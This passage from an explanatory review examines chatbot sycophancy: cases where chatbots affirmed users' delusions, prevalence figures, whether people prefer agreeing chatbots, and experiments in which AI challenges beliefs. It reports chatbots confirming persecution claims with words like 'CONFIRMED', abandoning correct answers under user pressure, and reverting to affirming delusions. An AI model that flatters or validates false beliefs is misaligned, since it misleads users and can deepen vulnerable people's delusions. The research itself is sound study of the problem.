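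Starting a new conversation may not break the cycle. One user in the logs pasted the same message into many conversations to bring back the chatbot's personality, and memory features could carry over some of the earlier material automatically.

The estimates show that one event tends to come before another, but that doesn't establish that the first caused the second. If a user and a chatbot spend an hour on the same theory, both will produce many delusional messages. Each one's messages will then help predict the other's, even if neither influences the other.

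The way messages were labeled may also make the links look stronger than they are. The language model was given the three previous messages along with each one it labeled, so a delusional message may have made it more likely to label the next one delusional. About a third of the user messages it flagged weren't delusional according to most human raters. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't account for errors in the labels.

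### How common are these conversations?

We can't estimate how often this happens from the 19 users, because the researchers included only people whose logs showed delusions. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked at ordinary use. They had language models classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Some of these researchers worked at Anthropic.

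In 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, they found a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. This category includes chatbots making up information as well as confirming delusional beliefs. In 0.048%, or about one in 2,100, users showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief, such as thanking Claude for opening their eyes or acting on a supposed conspiracy. Most of these users still held the belief when the conversation ended.

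At the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 classified as severe. The number of people affected could be lower, because one person may have many such conversations. Classification errors also matter more because severe conversations are rare. If the classifier wrongly flagged one ordinary conversation in 2,000, most of those classified as severe would be mistakes.

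The study supports the idea that agreement plays a part. The most common way Claude could distort someone's beliefs was to validate what they already thought, and outright fabrication was much rarer. In one group of conversations, Claude answered claims of surveillance and persecution with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN", and users built larger theories on each confirmation.

Most of the conversations that could distort beliefs about reality escalated as they went on. Conversations in which people asked Claude for moral verdicts, such as whether a partner was abusive, mostly stayed at the same level. Growth may therefore depend on the topic, since a conspiracy theory can always expand to include another neighbour or government agency, while a verdict on a quarrel has less room to grow. The researchers looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell whether a person's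 beliefs kept escalating across conversations.

The three-week experiment would almost certainly have missed effects this rare. If people were evenly divided among its four groups, the group with the agreeing chatbot had about 4,000 conversations. At a rate of 0.048%, only about two of those would show signs of a distorted belief.

*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* uses clinical records and reports a prevalence of 0.013%, counting only patients with a diagnosis of psychosis. Conversations that made symptoms worse were most common among people in their first episode. The number of cases was high after the release of GPT-4o, which was known for sycophancy, but more people were also using chatbots by then, and doctors may have become more likely to ask about them.

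OpenAI has said that 0.07% of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is about 560,000 people, according to the case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*. The figure includes signs from any cause, and among 800 million weekly users, many would have psychosis or mania in any given week even if chatbots didn't exist.

### Did the chatbots cause the delusions?

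Answering this requires knowing what would have happened to the same people without a chatbot. Individual cases show why that is difficult. In *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (2026), Palaniyappan and Krishnadas describe a 19-year-old who believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. After he had been diagnosed and treated for six weeks, his parents noticed him becoming more secretive, and he began spending most evenings talking to an AI. The chatbot can't have started his illness, but it may have made the illness harder to treat. In the case of substance-induced psychosis, drugs provide another explanation.

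Radio and television have also long appeared in people's delusions, and Mehta and colleagues note that they shaped the content of those delusions without necessarily causing them. Someone who would once have heard secret messages on the radio may now find them in ChatGPT. But unlike a radio, a chatbot can reply and agree with the person, so the comparison doesn't rule out a stronger effect from chatbots.

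Even if chatbots rarely cause delusions from nothing, they could make existing ones more serious. Mehta and colleagues point out that unusual beliefs are fairly common, and that clinical delusions differ in how firmly people hold them, how much they dwell on them and how much distress they cause. A chatbot that will discuss a theory approvingly at any hour could plausibly increase the first two. However, the logs record what people typed, which is only an indirect sign of what they believed. The review *The Parallel Consultation* concludes that current evidence can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis, and notes that "AI-associated psychosis" isn't an established diagnosis.

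An experiment designed to make people delusional would be unethical, but researchers can simulate the users instead. *AI Psychosis* (2026) built simulated users from people's past Reddit posts and found that delusion-related language was much easier to contain when the chatbot adjusted its replies to how much of it the user had been producing. Simulations like this are useful for comparing chatbots, but a simulated user has no beliefs, so the results can't show how a real person would respond.

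An experiment in the opposite direction would be easier to justify. A company could randomly give some users a version of its chatbot that agrees less, and compare how often the two groups show signs of adopting distorted beliefs. If the usual rate is 0.048% of conversations, about 100,000 conversations in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall by half. The experiment would need somewhat more conversations if the same people have several each. Large AI companies have that many conversations in well under a day.

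## Do people choose the AI that agrees with them?

In most experiments, researchers decide which chatbot each person uses. Outside experiments, people choose for themselves, and companies have good reason to build chatbots that people keep using. If people prefer chatbots that agree with them, even a small effect on beliefs could reach hundreds of millions of users. But if they prefer chatbots that argue with them, most will stop using the agreeing ones, which will then do little harm.

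People in experiments usually prefer agreement to criticism, and they often mistake it for fairness. But they don't seem to want more agreement than ordinary chatbots give. In the largest test, extra agreement made a chatbot slightly less popular.

### Agreement or criticism

In the political experiments in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, people consistently preferred agreeing chatbots to challenging ones and chose to talk to them. Cheng and colleagues found a similar preference in personal conflicts. People rated an AI's replies 9 to 15% higher in quality when it took their side than when it told them they were wrong. They also rated their likelihood of returning with similar questions 13% higher and their trust in the AI 6 to 9% higher.

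A rough calculation from the margins of error gives a Cohen's d of about 0.3 for the live chats, both for the difference in quality ratings and for the difference in how likely people said they were to return. That is modest, considering that the less popular chatbot was told to treat people's behaviour as morally unacceptable.

Ibrahim and colleagues gave people a fairer choice. 500 people each described a personal situation and discussed it briefly with each of three chatbots: one agreeing, one neutral and one challenging. The chatbots appeared in random order as Models A, B and C. Asked which one they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% picked the agreeing chatbot, compared with the third expected by chance. Neither the topic nor the order detectably affected their choice.

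The people who picked the agreeing chatbot mostly said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than anyone else to say their choice gave the most useful advice. Those who picked the challenging chatbot more often said it gave the most objective advice. In the same team's experiment with 391 people, the agreeing chatbot scored higher than the neutral one for emotional support (d = 0.54) and for making people feel valued (d = 0.73), but not detectably higher for practical advice and new perspectives (d = 0.07).

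In three small experiments with 205 people in total, *Shared Similarity Between Humans and Chatbots* found that participants were more willing to seek social support from chatbots with attitudes like their own.

Still, 45.4% of the people who chose among three chatbots preferred one that didn't agree with them.

### Why agreement can look unbiased

People who recognise that a chatbot is on their side can discount what it tells them. But Rathje and colleagues found that people saw the agreeing chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased, although both had instructions to take a side.

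*In Search of Vivid Deliberation or Reinforcing Echo* reports a similar pattern with answers from ChatGPT. In one of its experiments, 970 people read political answers that supported their view, opposed it or gave both sides. They found the opposing answers the least credible, and reading those answers made them look for more information that supported their own view.

Vanity may explain some of this, but even a careful reasoner would trust a source more if it agreed with them. Suppose someone is 80% sure that a policy works, and thinks a new chatbot is equally likely to be an expert that is always right or a fraud that answers at random. They should expect an expert to agree with them 80% of the time and a fraud 50% of the time. If the chatbot agrees, their estimate of the chance that it is an expert should rise from 50% to about 62%. If it disagrees, their estimate should fall to about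 29%. This reasoning is mistaken because it leaves out a third kind of chatbot, which agrees with everyone.

Obvious flattery can reveal that a chatbot is trying to please the user. Sun and Wang found that taking the user's side increased trust only when the chatbot paid no compliments. In two studies by Rehani and colleagues, people put less trust in chatbots that seemed more fawning (correlations of −0.26 and −0.34) and more trust in chatbots that seemed more excited (0.24 and 0.25). Uncritical agreement had almost no correlation with trust. These correlations don't establish cause, but they fit the idea that people object to fawning more than to agreement.

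A chatbot can also earn trust without taking the user's side. *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust* (Dolan, 2026) describes research in which people with strong conspiracy beliefs responded well to news chatbots that gave balanced viewpoints. Someone who suspects the media of hiding things may see a range of viewpoints as a sign of honesty.

### Do people want more agreement than they already get?

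In the preference experiments, people chose between chatbots that agreed with them and chatbots that criticised them. The three-way choice also included a neutral chatbot that offered no validation. But companies have to decide whether to make their existing chatbots more agreeable. To find out whether users would prefer that, we need to compare agreeing chatbots with default ones.

Conlon and Schwardmann did this in their experiment on 30 decisions, where people talked to both kinds of chatbot without knowing how they differed. After each conversation, people rated how useful and enjoyable it was from 1 to 5. They also said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later decision, knowing that the researchers would act on some of these choices.

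People rated the agreeing chatbot 0.07 points lower than the default one for usefulness and 0.03 points lower for enjoyment. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though this difference was only borderline significant. The agreeing chatbot was still popular, since about 65% of people overall wanted the same chatbot again, but a company would have gained nothing from the extra agreement.

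People cared more about which model they were talking to than whether it agreed with them. They rated GPT-5.2 higher than the older GPT-4o, by 0.18 points for usefulness and 0.12 points for enjoyment, and were over 5 percentage points more likely to choose it again. This suggests that companies have more to gain from making their models better than from making them more agreeable.

Most of those decisions were about money, where people may care more about getting the right answer than about feeling understood. Hall and Hart tested relationship problems, where reassurance should be more welcome. According to *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026), 438 people each chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with an agreeing, challenging or default chatbot.

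People liked the agreeing chatbot more than the challenging one, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth. Even when the topic was relationships, the default chatbot had much the same effects on enjoyment and effort as the agreeing one.

Hall and Hart ask in their title whether AI makes people think less carefully or whether people's taste for validation leads to AI that has this effect. Lee reports that they lean toward the second answer. The experiment supports only part of that answer, because people preferred the chatbot that asked less of them, but a single conversation can't show how that preference shaped the chatbots companies sell. Lee also points out that the researchers measured how much people felt they had learned, not whether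 they made better decisions.

### Accuracy and approval

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of a small model, GPT-5.4-mini. One was a default chatbot. Another was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, while staying respectful and not disagreeing for the sake of it. The other two were designed to agree with the user. The milder one could still raise concerns gently, while the other was told to support the user even at the expense of the facts.

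The researchers first tested how well each version stuck to its answers to factual questions when a simulated user kept disputing them and insisting on a wrong answer. They then had 200 Americans each discuss three topics with one of the chatbots: moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. The satisfaction column below shows the difference from the default chatbot on a five-point scale, calculated from the paper's adjusted comparisons.

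| Chatbot | Correct answers after pressure | Satisfaction compared with default | Discussions that made opinions more extreme | Discussions that lowered confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | −0.64 | 19.0% | 13.9% |
| Default | 59.6% | 0 | 28.3% | 3.6% |
| Mildly agreeing | 44.7% | −0.17 | 28.0% | 7.0% |
| Strongly agreeing | 8.7% | −0.12 | 26.4% | 9.7% |

People were clearly less satisfied with the accuracy-first chatbot than with any of the others. They also found it less respectful, rating it 3.66 compared with 4.47 for the strongly agreeing one, and trusted it less than the default chatbot. Neither agreeing chatbot did significantly better or worse than the default one on any of these ratings. With only about 50 people in each group, though, the researchers could easily have missed a difference of 0.3 points, and Conlon and Schwardmann found effects much smaller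 than that.

The last two columns cover extremity and certainty. Opinions moved away from the midpoint less often with the accuracy-first chatbot than with the others, but Naveed and Fain report no test of that difference, and it could be due to chance. Confidence fell more often with the accuracy-first chatbot than with the default one. That difference was significant by itself but only borderline after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes. Average confidence rose by 0.38 points on a five-point scale and did not differ significantly between the chatbots.

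In a second study, 198 other people wrote two complaint emails, got feedback from one of the four chatbots and revised their drafts. People with the accuracy-first chatbot added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 for the mildly agreeing one, but a language model rated the final emails equally good. This is a reason to be careful with Hall and Hart's finding about longer replies, because people can put more effort into their writing without improving it. However, complaint emails are fairly easy to write, so there may not have been much to improve.

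It is also unclear what people disliked about the accuracy-first chatbot, because Naveed and Fain acknowledge that their instructions changed its tone as well as how often it agreed. If people mainly disliked its tone, a company could fix that without making the chatbot less accurate. People also never saw the chatbot resist pressure on the factual questions, so we can't conclude that they knowingly preferred a less accurate assistant.

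### Enough agreement already

People may like agreement only up to a point, which would reconcile these results. They preferred agreeing chatbots to ones that criticized them or gave carefully neutral advice. In the three experiments that compared agreeing chatbots with a default chatbot, the agreeing ones did about as well or slightly worse. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already give close to the amount of validation that users like best.

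That would probably not be a coincidence, since companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings. It would also help explain why models released since 2024 haven't become steadily more sycophantic. But the same preference gives companies little reason to make chatbots agree less. People were less satisfied with the accuracy-first chatbot after only three or four exchanges on each topic, even though it was much more reliable under pressure.

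Reducing agreement doesn't seem technically difficult. Lee describes a test by de la Rosa and Madisetti at Georgia Tech, who simulated 1,280 conversations between eight AI models and users with delusional beliefs. Telling the models not to reinforce beliefs just to please the user cut the number of replies that affirmed a delusion by 73.8%. Because the users were simulated, we don't know whether the change would help real people or whether they would accept it.

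People may also differ in how much agreement they prefer. An average preference close to the default could hide a minority who would choose far more agreement, and who may be the people it affects most. If a company offers a menu of personalities, someone who already likes an agreeable chatbot may choose an even more agreeable one. Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that offering such choices would solve the problem, because most people in their experiment picked the agreeing chatbot after trying the alternatives.

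The experiments also measured people's first impressions, and nobody tracked whether people chose to come back to a chatbot over several months. People might tire of constant agreement, or come to trust a critical chatbot whose warnings turn out to be right. First impressions also misled OpenAI in its small trial of the flattering GPT-4o update.

People say they want something different. *Designed to Agree* mentions a survey in which chatbot users asked to be challenged and corrected more. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more than any other quality they wanted from AI. When Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people about a personal situation, participants wanted emotional support far more from someone close to them than from an AI (d = 0.77), but wanted practical advice about equally from both.

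People may be giving the answer that sounds more admirable, or they may be thinking of different situations. Someone can want a chatbot to correct their tax return but not their account of a breakup. Conlon and Schwardmann found some support for this second explanation when they asked people, before each decision, whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or save the conversation for a later decision. People chose AI more often when a decision was complicated or had a right answer, and less often when it was moral. They didn't favour AI for decisions where it did less to bring the two sides together.

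### How people ask for agreement

People can also get agreement without choosing an agreeable chatbot, because the wording of a question affects the answer. Batista and Griffiths begin *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* with an example. If you ask a chatbot whether films are getting longer or it's just you, it will probably agree that they are, and it will probably also agree if you ask whether they are getting shorter.

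Search engines could reinforce people's beliefs before chatbots existed. Someone who thinks caffeine is unhealthy might search for "caffeine risks", while someone who thinks it is healthy might search for "caffeine benefits", and each gets relevant results that support what they already believed. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports this pattern on topics such as caffeine, crime rates and nuclear energy, with both Google and ChatGPT. It can happen without any intended bias, because results that exactly match a slanted question will share its slant.

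Conversation with AI might make people more likely to seek information that agrees with them. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, compared ordinary web search with an early conversational search system built on a language model. People asked more one-sided questions in conversation, and the slant grew when the system had instructions to support their view. AI companies have since built web search into chatbots that millions of people use, so the comparison matters more now, although the systems have changed a great deal.

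Other evidence suggests that most people don't deliberately ask AI to support their views. *In Search of Vivid Deliberation or Reinforcing Echo* found only limited signs that more than 1,000 people typing to ChatGPT about political topics were seeking their own side's arguments, and no signs that they were avoiding the other side's. The preference was clearer in another of its experiments, in which 495 people chose from previews of ChatGPT's arguments and picked more that supported their view than opposed it. People with more intellectual humility were more open to a range of information, whether or not it matched their views.

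A chatbot can give a slanted answer to a neutral question if the user reveals an opinion. Naveed and Fain had their chatbots comment on poems, arguments and mathematical work, with and without a remark from the user. Among the cases where the default chatbot's feedback changed, it became more positive in 95% when the user claimed to really like the work, 80% when the user claimed to have written it, and 2% when the user claimed to really dislike it.

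Users can also get a chatbot to agree with them by rejecting its first answer. In the pressure test, the default chatbot ended up with the right answer only 60% of the time, compared with 82% for the accuracy-first version of the same model. The two versions scored almost the same on a separate test of general knowledge without any pressure, so the gap came from the default chatbot's greater tendency to give way rather than from a lack of knowledge.

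Lee suggests listing the options without revealing which one you favour. The feedback results suggest that this could help, though it is hard to describe a painful breakup without showing whose side you are on. Lee's approach also depends on people noticing that their question is slanted. Leung and Urminsky had limited success getting people to correct for their own narrow searches. Changing the software worked better. People revised their beliefs more when a search engine or chatbot answered a broader question than the one they had typed.

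## Does an AI that presents the other side leave people more open?

Even if AI that agrees with people closes their minds, AI that disagrees with them or speaks for their opponents may not open them, and might even close them further. Research on social media gives some reason for this doubt. In a 2018 experiment by Bail and colleagues, messages from the other side could make Twitter users more polarized. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) describes two later discouraging findings from Twitter. People whose feeds leaned toward the other side didn't feel they understood it any better, and recommending accounts with opposing views made people less willing to talk to an opponent.

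But Levy found no backlash against opposing news on Facebook. And unlike a feed, a chatbot lets people answer back in private. In the chatbot experiments so far, hearing the other side hasn't made people's views more extreme on average. It has often made them feel warmer toward their opponents, though most of that warmth faded within weeks. The effects of factual arguments against conspiracy theories lasted longer.

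Even a clear success for challenging chatbots wouldn't prove that agreement closes minds, because agreement could leave people unchanged.

### A chatbot before a conversation with a person

In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, 83 students spent about five minutes talking with GPT-3.5 chatbots about whether economic growth helps protect the environment. One chatbot agreed with whatever they said and added a supporting argument, another disagreed and argued back, and a third gave one argument on each side. The students then discussed the same topic with a person who was secretly helping the researchers. Following a script, this person disagreed with them and gradually worked toward a consensus.

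After talking to the opposing chatbot, 59% of students had changed their stance, compared with 31% for the balanced chatbot and 33% for the agreeing one. The opposing chatbot's difference from the balanced one was statistically significant, but its difference from the agreeing one just missed the usual threshold. A third of the students whose chatbot agreed with everything they said still changed their stance, so many students can't have held firm views to begin with. The researchers acknowledge that the topic probably wasn't part of anyone's identity and that the result may not carry over to politics or religion.

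The agreeing chatbot may have made students more willing to agree with the other person in the conversation that followed. They explicitly agreed in 49% of their turns, compared with 39% after the balanced chatbot and 31% after the opposing one. Remarks such as "You make a good point" counted as agreement, so the figures partly reflect how readily people grant that an opponent has a case. If agreement from AI made people more dismissive, we would expect the opposite pattern.

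The researchers suggest that the students copied the chatbot's affirming manner. However, the conversation couldn't end until both people agreed, so some of the agreement may have been politeness. Only the difference between the agreeing and opposing chatbots was significant. The researchers also treated 502 turns from 83 people as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

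The chatbots also seemed to affect what students noticed about the other person. Among students who had a good impression, those who had used the opposing chatbot mostly praised that person's reasoning, while the rest more often mentioned friendliness.

### Agreement from an unexpected side

People expect their political opponents to disagree with them, so they may learn little from hearing that disagreement. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, argue that a conversation reduces hostility most when the speaker's opinion differs from what people expect of the speaker's party. They asked 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans to choose a political issue and write down their position. Each participant then had up to four exchanges with a GPT-4.1 chatbot, which spoke as a member of either their own party or the other one and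 either agreed or disagreed with them.

The researchers compared the other three groups with people whose chatbot belonged to their party and agreed with them. This chatbot most resembles a sycophantic one.

| Difference from a chatbot of one's own party that agreed | Own party, disagreed | Other party, agreed | Other party, disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in warmth toward the two parties (points on a 0–100 thermometer) | −3.1 | −5.3 | −3.0 |
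| Satisfaction with the conversation (five-point scale) | −0.80 | −0.28 | −0.71 |
| Willingness to discuss politics with the chatbot's party (five-point scale) | −0.23 | −0.63 | −0.82 |

When a chatbot from their own party disagreed with people, the gap in warmth between the parties narrowed mainly because people felt colder toward their own party, which has little to do with openness to the other one. When a chatbot from the other party agreed with them, the gap narrowed because they felt 4.3 points warmer toward that party. Its members' views also seemed 11 points closer to their own. So being agreed with can reduce hostility if the agreement seems to come from an opponent.

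That kind of agreement could also mislead people, because a chatbot told to share every user's opinion is a poor guide to what the other party thinks. Many people overestimate how extreme their opponents are, so the chatbot may have corrected some mistakes. But it would have been just as agreeable to someone who already saw their opponents accurately.

The third group's result is less reliable. The extra warmth toward a disagreeing opponent disappeared when Kim and colleagues analyzed only the people who had correctly identified the chatbot's stance. They suspect that some of the warmth came from the instruction to stay civil.

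None of the conversations detectably changed how far people's positions were from the midpoint. This seems to conflict with the political experiments by Rathje and colleagues, in which a challenging chatbot reduced extremity and an agreeing one increased it. One possible reason is that people were rating their agreement with a summary of an opinion they had just written and approved, so many probably started near the top of the scale, with little room for an agreeing chatbot to raise their ratings. That doesn't explain why disagreement didn't lower them, but four exchanges may be too few to change someone's mind about an issue they chose because it mattered to them.

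At least four weeks later, 82% of participants answered a second survey, and nearly all the differences had disappeared. But those who had heard a member of their own party disagree still saw that party as 3.9 points further from their own views.

The figures for willingness to talk again make the other party's chatbots look worse than they should, because the question was about the party the chatbot represented, and most people presumably prefer discussing politics with their own side. Among people whose chatbots came from the same party, disagreement lowered willingness by only about 0.2 points.

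### Meeting a typical opponent

In five preregistered studies with a total of 3,960 people, Lira Luttges and colleagues instructed chatbots to answer as a typical member of the other party, and instructed people to find out what that party thinks. The chatbots were not told to agree or disagree with people.

The first measured how much people wanted to avoid such a conversation. Participants chose repeatedly between discussing immigration with an opponent for three minutes and thinking about their own death for some amount of time. On average, they found talking with a real opponent about as unpleasant as thinking about death for 9.65 minutes, compared with 5.06 minutes for a chatbot playing an opponent.

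In the second study, 500 people spent ten minutes asking a chatbot about environmental policy. Afterwards they felt 4.3 points warmer toward the other party, and their estimates of its members' attitudes were 0.39 points more accurate on a five-point scale. The study had no comparison group, so answering the same questions twice may have contributed to these changes.

The chatbots improved people's estimates of the other party's views, even though the chatbots exaggerated those views. The chatbot playing a Republican scored 3.08 out of 5 for concern about buying environmentally friendly products, while real Republicans averaged 3.73. But Democrats had thought the average Republican opposed such products, so the chatbot still brought them closer to the truth. Republicans, who started with a better idea of Democrats' views, learned less.

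A third study provided the missing comparison. It randomly assigned 679 Democrats to talk to a chatbot playing a Republican, talk to a chatbot that debated cats versus dogs, or play the arcade game Space Invaders. Those who talked to the "Republican" rated Republicans at 29.2 out of 100, compared with about 17 in both other groups. The effect was medium-sized (d = 0.58 and 0.59), though their rating of Republicans was still cold.

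The fourth study measured willingness to listen by what people did. After five minutes with a chatbot, 1,069 people chose between a three-minute conversation with a real member of the other party and three minutes of thinking about death, and then had to do it. Among those whose chatbot had played a political opponent, 67% chose the conversation, compared with 61% of those who had discussed cats and dogs. This is better evidence of openness than a questionnaire. Still, about a third of people chose to think about death, and we can't tell from this experiment how many would have talked to an opponent if the alternative had been pleasant.

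In the last study, with 1,104 Democrats, five minutes with the "Republican" raised warmth by 9.75 points. A week later, about 1 point of that increase remained, which was not statistically significant. When the researchers combined this result with a follow-up of the third study, they found a small lasting effect (d = 0.12), mostly among the more extreme half of Democrats.

Lira Luttges and colleagues think that information mattered more than friendliness. When a language model rated the conversations, the chatbots playing opponents differed most from the cats-and-dogs chatbots in how much they contradicted stereotypes. This isn't strong evidence, because chatbots discussing cats and dogs have no opportunity to contradict stereotypes about Republicans. Stronger evidence comes from the second study, where people whose beliefs became more accurate also tended to become warmer, though accuracy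 may not have caused the warmth.

Curiosity may also be part of the explanation. People were asked to learn about the other party, and in the third study they played the role of policy researchers, so they had no reason to defend their own views. Someone who opens a chatbot to win an argument might react differently.

### Arguing with an AI

In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) had 469 Americans debate or discuss an issue such as postal voting with GPT-5.1. Some defended their own view while the AI argued against it, and others argued against their own view while the AI defended it. Another 58 people wrote an essay alone, for or against their own view.

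People who defended their own view moved further toward the other side than people who played devil's advocate (d = 0.20). The gap between how favourably they judged people who agreed with them and people who disagreed also shrank more (d = 0.21). Classroom research suggests the opposite, that playing devil's advocate should open people's minds more.

This contrasts with the experiment by Brauer and colleagues, in which students' attitudes became more extreme as they repeated them to people on their own side. In the AI experiment, people also stated their view several times, but they heard a counterargument each time. Repeating an opinion may therefore be harmless, or even useful, when the listener disagrees.

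The devil's advocates' results are some of the most direct evidence that agreement from AI can make people less open. They had to argue for the other side, but the AI kept giving them good arguments for what they already believed. Afterwards, they reported less understanding of the other side's perspective than people who had written the opposing essay alone (d = 0.53). Zhu and colleagues suggest that hearing an apparently knowledgeable AI support their real opinion discouraged people from reconsidering it.

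That explanation is plausible, but the essay groups were small. If the researchers divided the 58 writers evenly, only about 29 wrote against their own view. About 17% of the devil's advocates failed to argue against the AI. Writing alone also gives people more time to develop the opposing case, so the interruptions may have mattered as much as the agreement.

Among the devil's advocates, feelings toward the other side improved more in a collaborative discussion, where the AI looked for common ground, than in a debate it tried to win (d = 0.26). For people defending their own view, debate and discussion worked about equally well.

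Two weeks later, 350 people completed a second session on a new issue. The earlier reduction in hostility had disappeared, but the questions were now about people on different sides of the new issue, so the reduction may have lasted longer toward the original opponents. The devil's advocates rated themselves as slightly better at seeing other people's perspectives than they had at the end of the first session (d = 0.17). Zhu and colleagues think arguments that people come up with themselves may take time to have an effect. They hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so the result needs to be replicated.

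### Facts against conspiracy theories

The best-known evidence that AI can challenge extreme beliefs comes from an older study, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds, while a control group discussed something unrelated.

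Among 2,044 believers, the conversations reduced belief by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. On a 100-point scale, that would take someone from 80 to 64, so a typical believer became less sure but didn't give up the theory. Belief in other conspiracy theories fell too. According to Axios' *Chatbots can chip away at belief in conspiracy theories* (2024), belief also fell among people whose theory was deeply entrenched and important to their identity, though not as much as among others.

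The study has since needed a correction. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan explains that the researchers hadn't consistently applied their rules for excluding participants, and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. *Science* published the warning while it checked their new analysis. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues released corrected data and an updated summary, the source of the figures above. They report that the direction, statistical significance and approximate size of the results didn't change.

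A later study, *Just the Facts* (2026), tested which parts of the conversation produce the effect. The effect persisted when the AI disclosed that it was trying to persuade people, when the researchers presented the exchange as a debate, and when they halved the length of the replies. A single message tailored to the person's theory also worked. The effect weakened substantially only when the researchers told the AI to persuade people without facts and arguments. Factual arguments were associated with larger changes in belief, while rapport, stories and appeals to empathy were not. Rathje and colleagues likewise found that facts mattered more than praise when a chatbot agreed with people.

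The method also works beyond the classic theories. Research published by the ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, found that short dialogues reduced belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested the approach soon after two crises, including the assassination of the American activist Charlie Kirk. It still reduced belief, even though fewer facts are available so early. A month later, people who had talked to the AI were no less inclined to believe conspiracy theories about a new mass shooting. Their belief in other popular theories was 3.3 points lower, but this difference was barely significant, and it was not significant after the researchers adjusted for who had returned for the follow-up. So people seem to learn why a particular theory is wrong more than they learn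 to doubt conspiracy theories in general.

An AI can also persuade people of things that are false, so being easy to persuade isn't the same as being open-minded. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), people named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the AI argued either for it or against it. The AI could raise belief as well as lower it, and people trusted it more when it argued for the conspiracy. A later conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the rise in belief. People evidently responded to arguments on either side, which protects them only if they hear both.

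It isn't clear why the effects of the conspiracy dialogues lasted for months while warmth toward opponents faded in a week or a month. Perhaps good evidence against a theory is still good two months later, whereas people's feelings about a political party change with the news. The conspiracy dialogues also addressed each person's own reasons for one belief, while the political chatbots had a few minutes to improve someone's opinion of tens of millions of people.

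### Which challenges will people accept?

A challenge helps only if people are willing to hear it, and being contradicted is unpleasant. In the experiment with 83 students, trust in the opposing chatbot averaged 4.56 out of 7, compared with 5.17 for the agreeing one and 5.49 for the balanced one. Some students found the opposing chatbot pushy. Others noticed that when they adopted its position, it switched sides to keep disagreeing, which made it seem unreliable. A chatbot that always disagrees has the same flaw as one that always agrees, because its position depends on the user's rather than on the evidence.

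People trusted the balanced chatbot most, but its users changed their minds no more often than users of the chatbot that agreed with them. That may be fine if the aim is for people to understand both sides, but it is a disadvantage if they believe something dangerous and false.

Some forms of challenge reduce users' satisfaction much less than others. In the experiment on party expectations, the chatbot that reduced hostility most posed as a member of the opposing party who agreed with the participant. It lowered satisfaction by only 0.28 points, about a third as much as a chatbot posing as a member of the participant's own party who disagreed. But a company could hardly have its chatbot pretend to be a Republican who agrees with every Democrat it talks to.

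Challenging people with facts seems more practical. One short message can work, and the AI can be open about its purpose, so a chatbot could answer the user's question and then add the strongest evidence on the other side. But the people in these experiments had agreed to take part, usually for pay. Kim and colleagues warn that committed partisans may never seek out such a conversation.

Companies could also make this the default by instructing their chatbots not to simply agree. The Georgia Tech simulation that Lee describes, publicized in October 2026, is encouraging, but it tested what models write, not what people believe.

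An instruction may also stop working partway through a conversation. *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them* (Luthra, 2026) tested several ways of correcting chatbots that were already affirming a simulated user's delusions, mostly using Claude Haiku 5.5. Telling the model to be honest made it challenge the user, but once the user returned to the original claims, it went back to affirming them within a few turns. The model criticised the same claims correctly when given them outside the conversation, so the problem wasn't a lack of knowledge.

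Luthra suspects that the model's own earlier approval outweighs a brief correction, but hasn't tested this. That explanation would fit Mehta and colleagues' analysis of real delusional conversations, in which a chatbot's earlier messages had the largest influence on its later ones. The tests with simulated users were small, but they suggest that people who think a chatbot has been flattering them will probably get a more honest answer by putting the claim to it in a new conversation, with its memory switched off, than by demanding honesty halfway through the old one.
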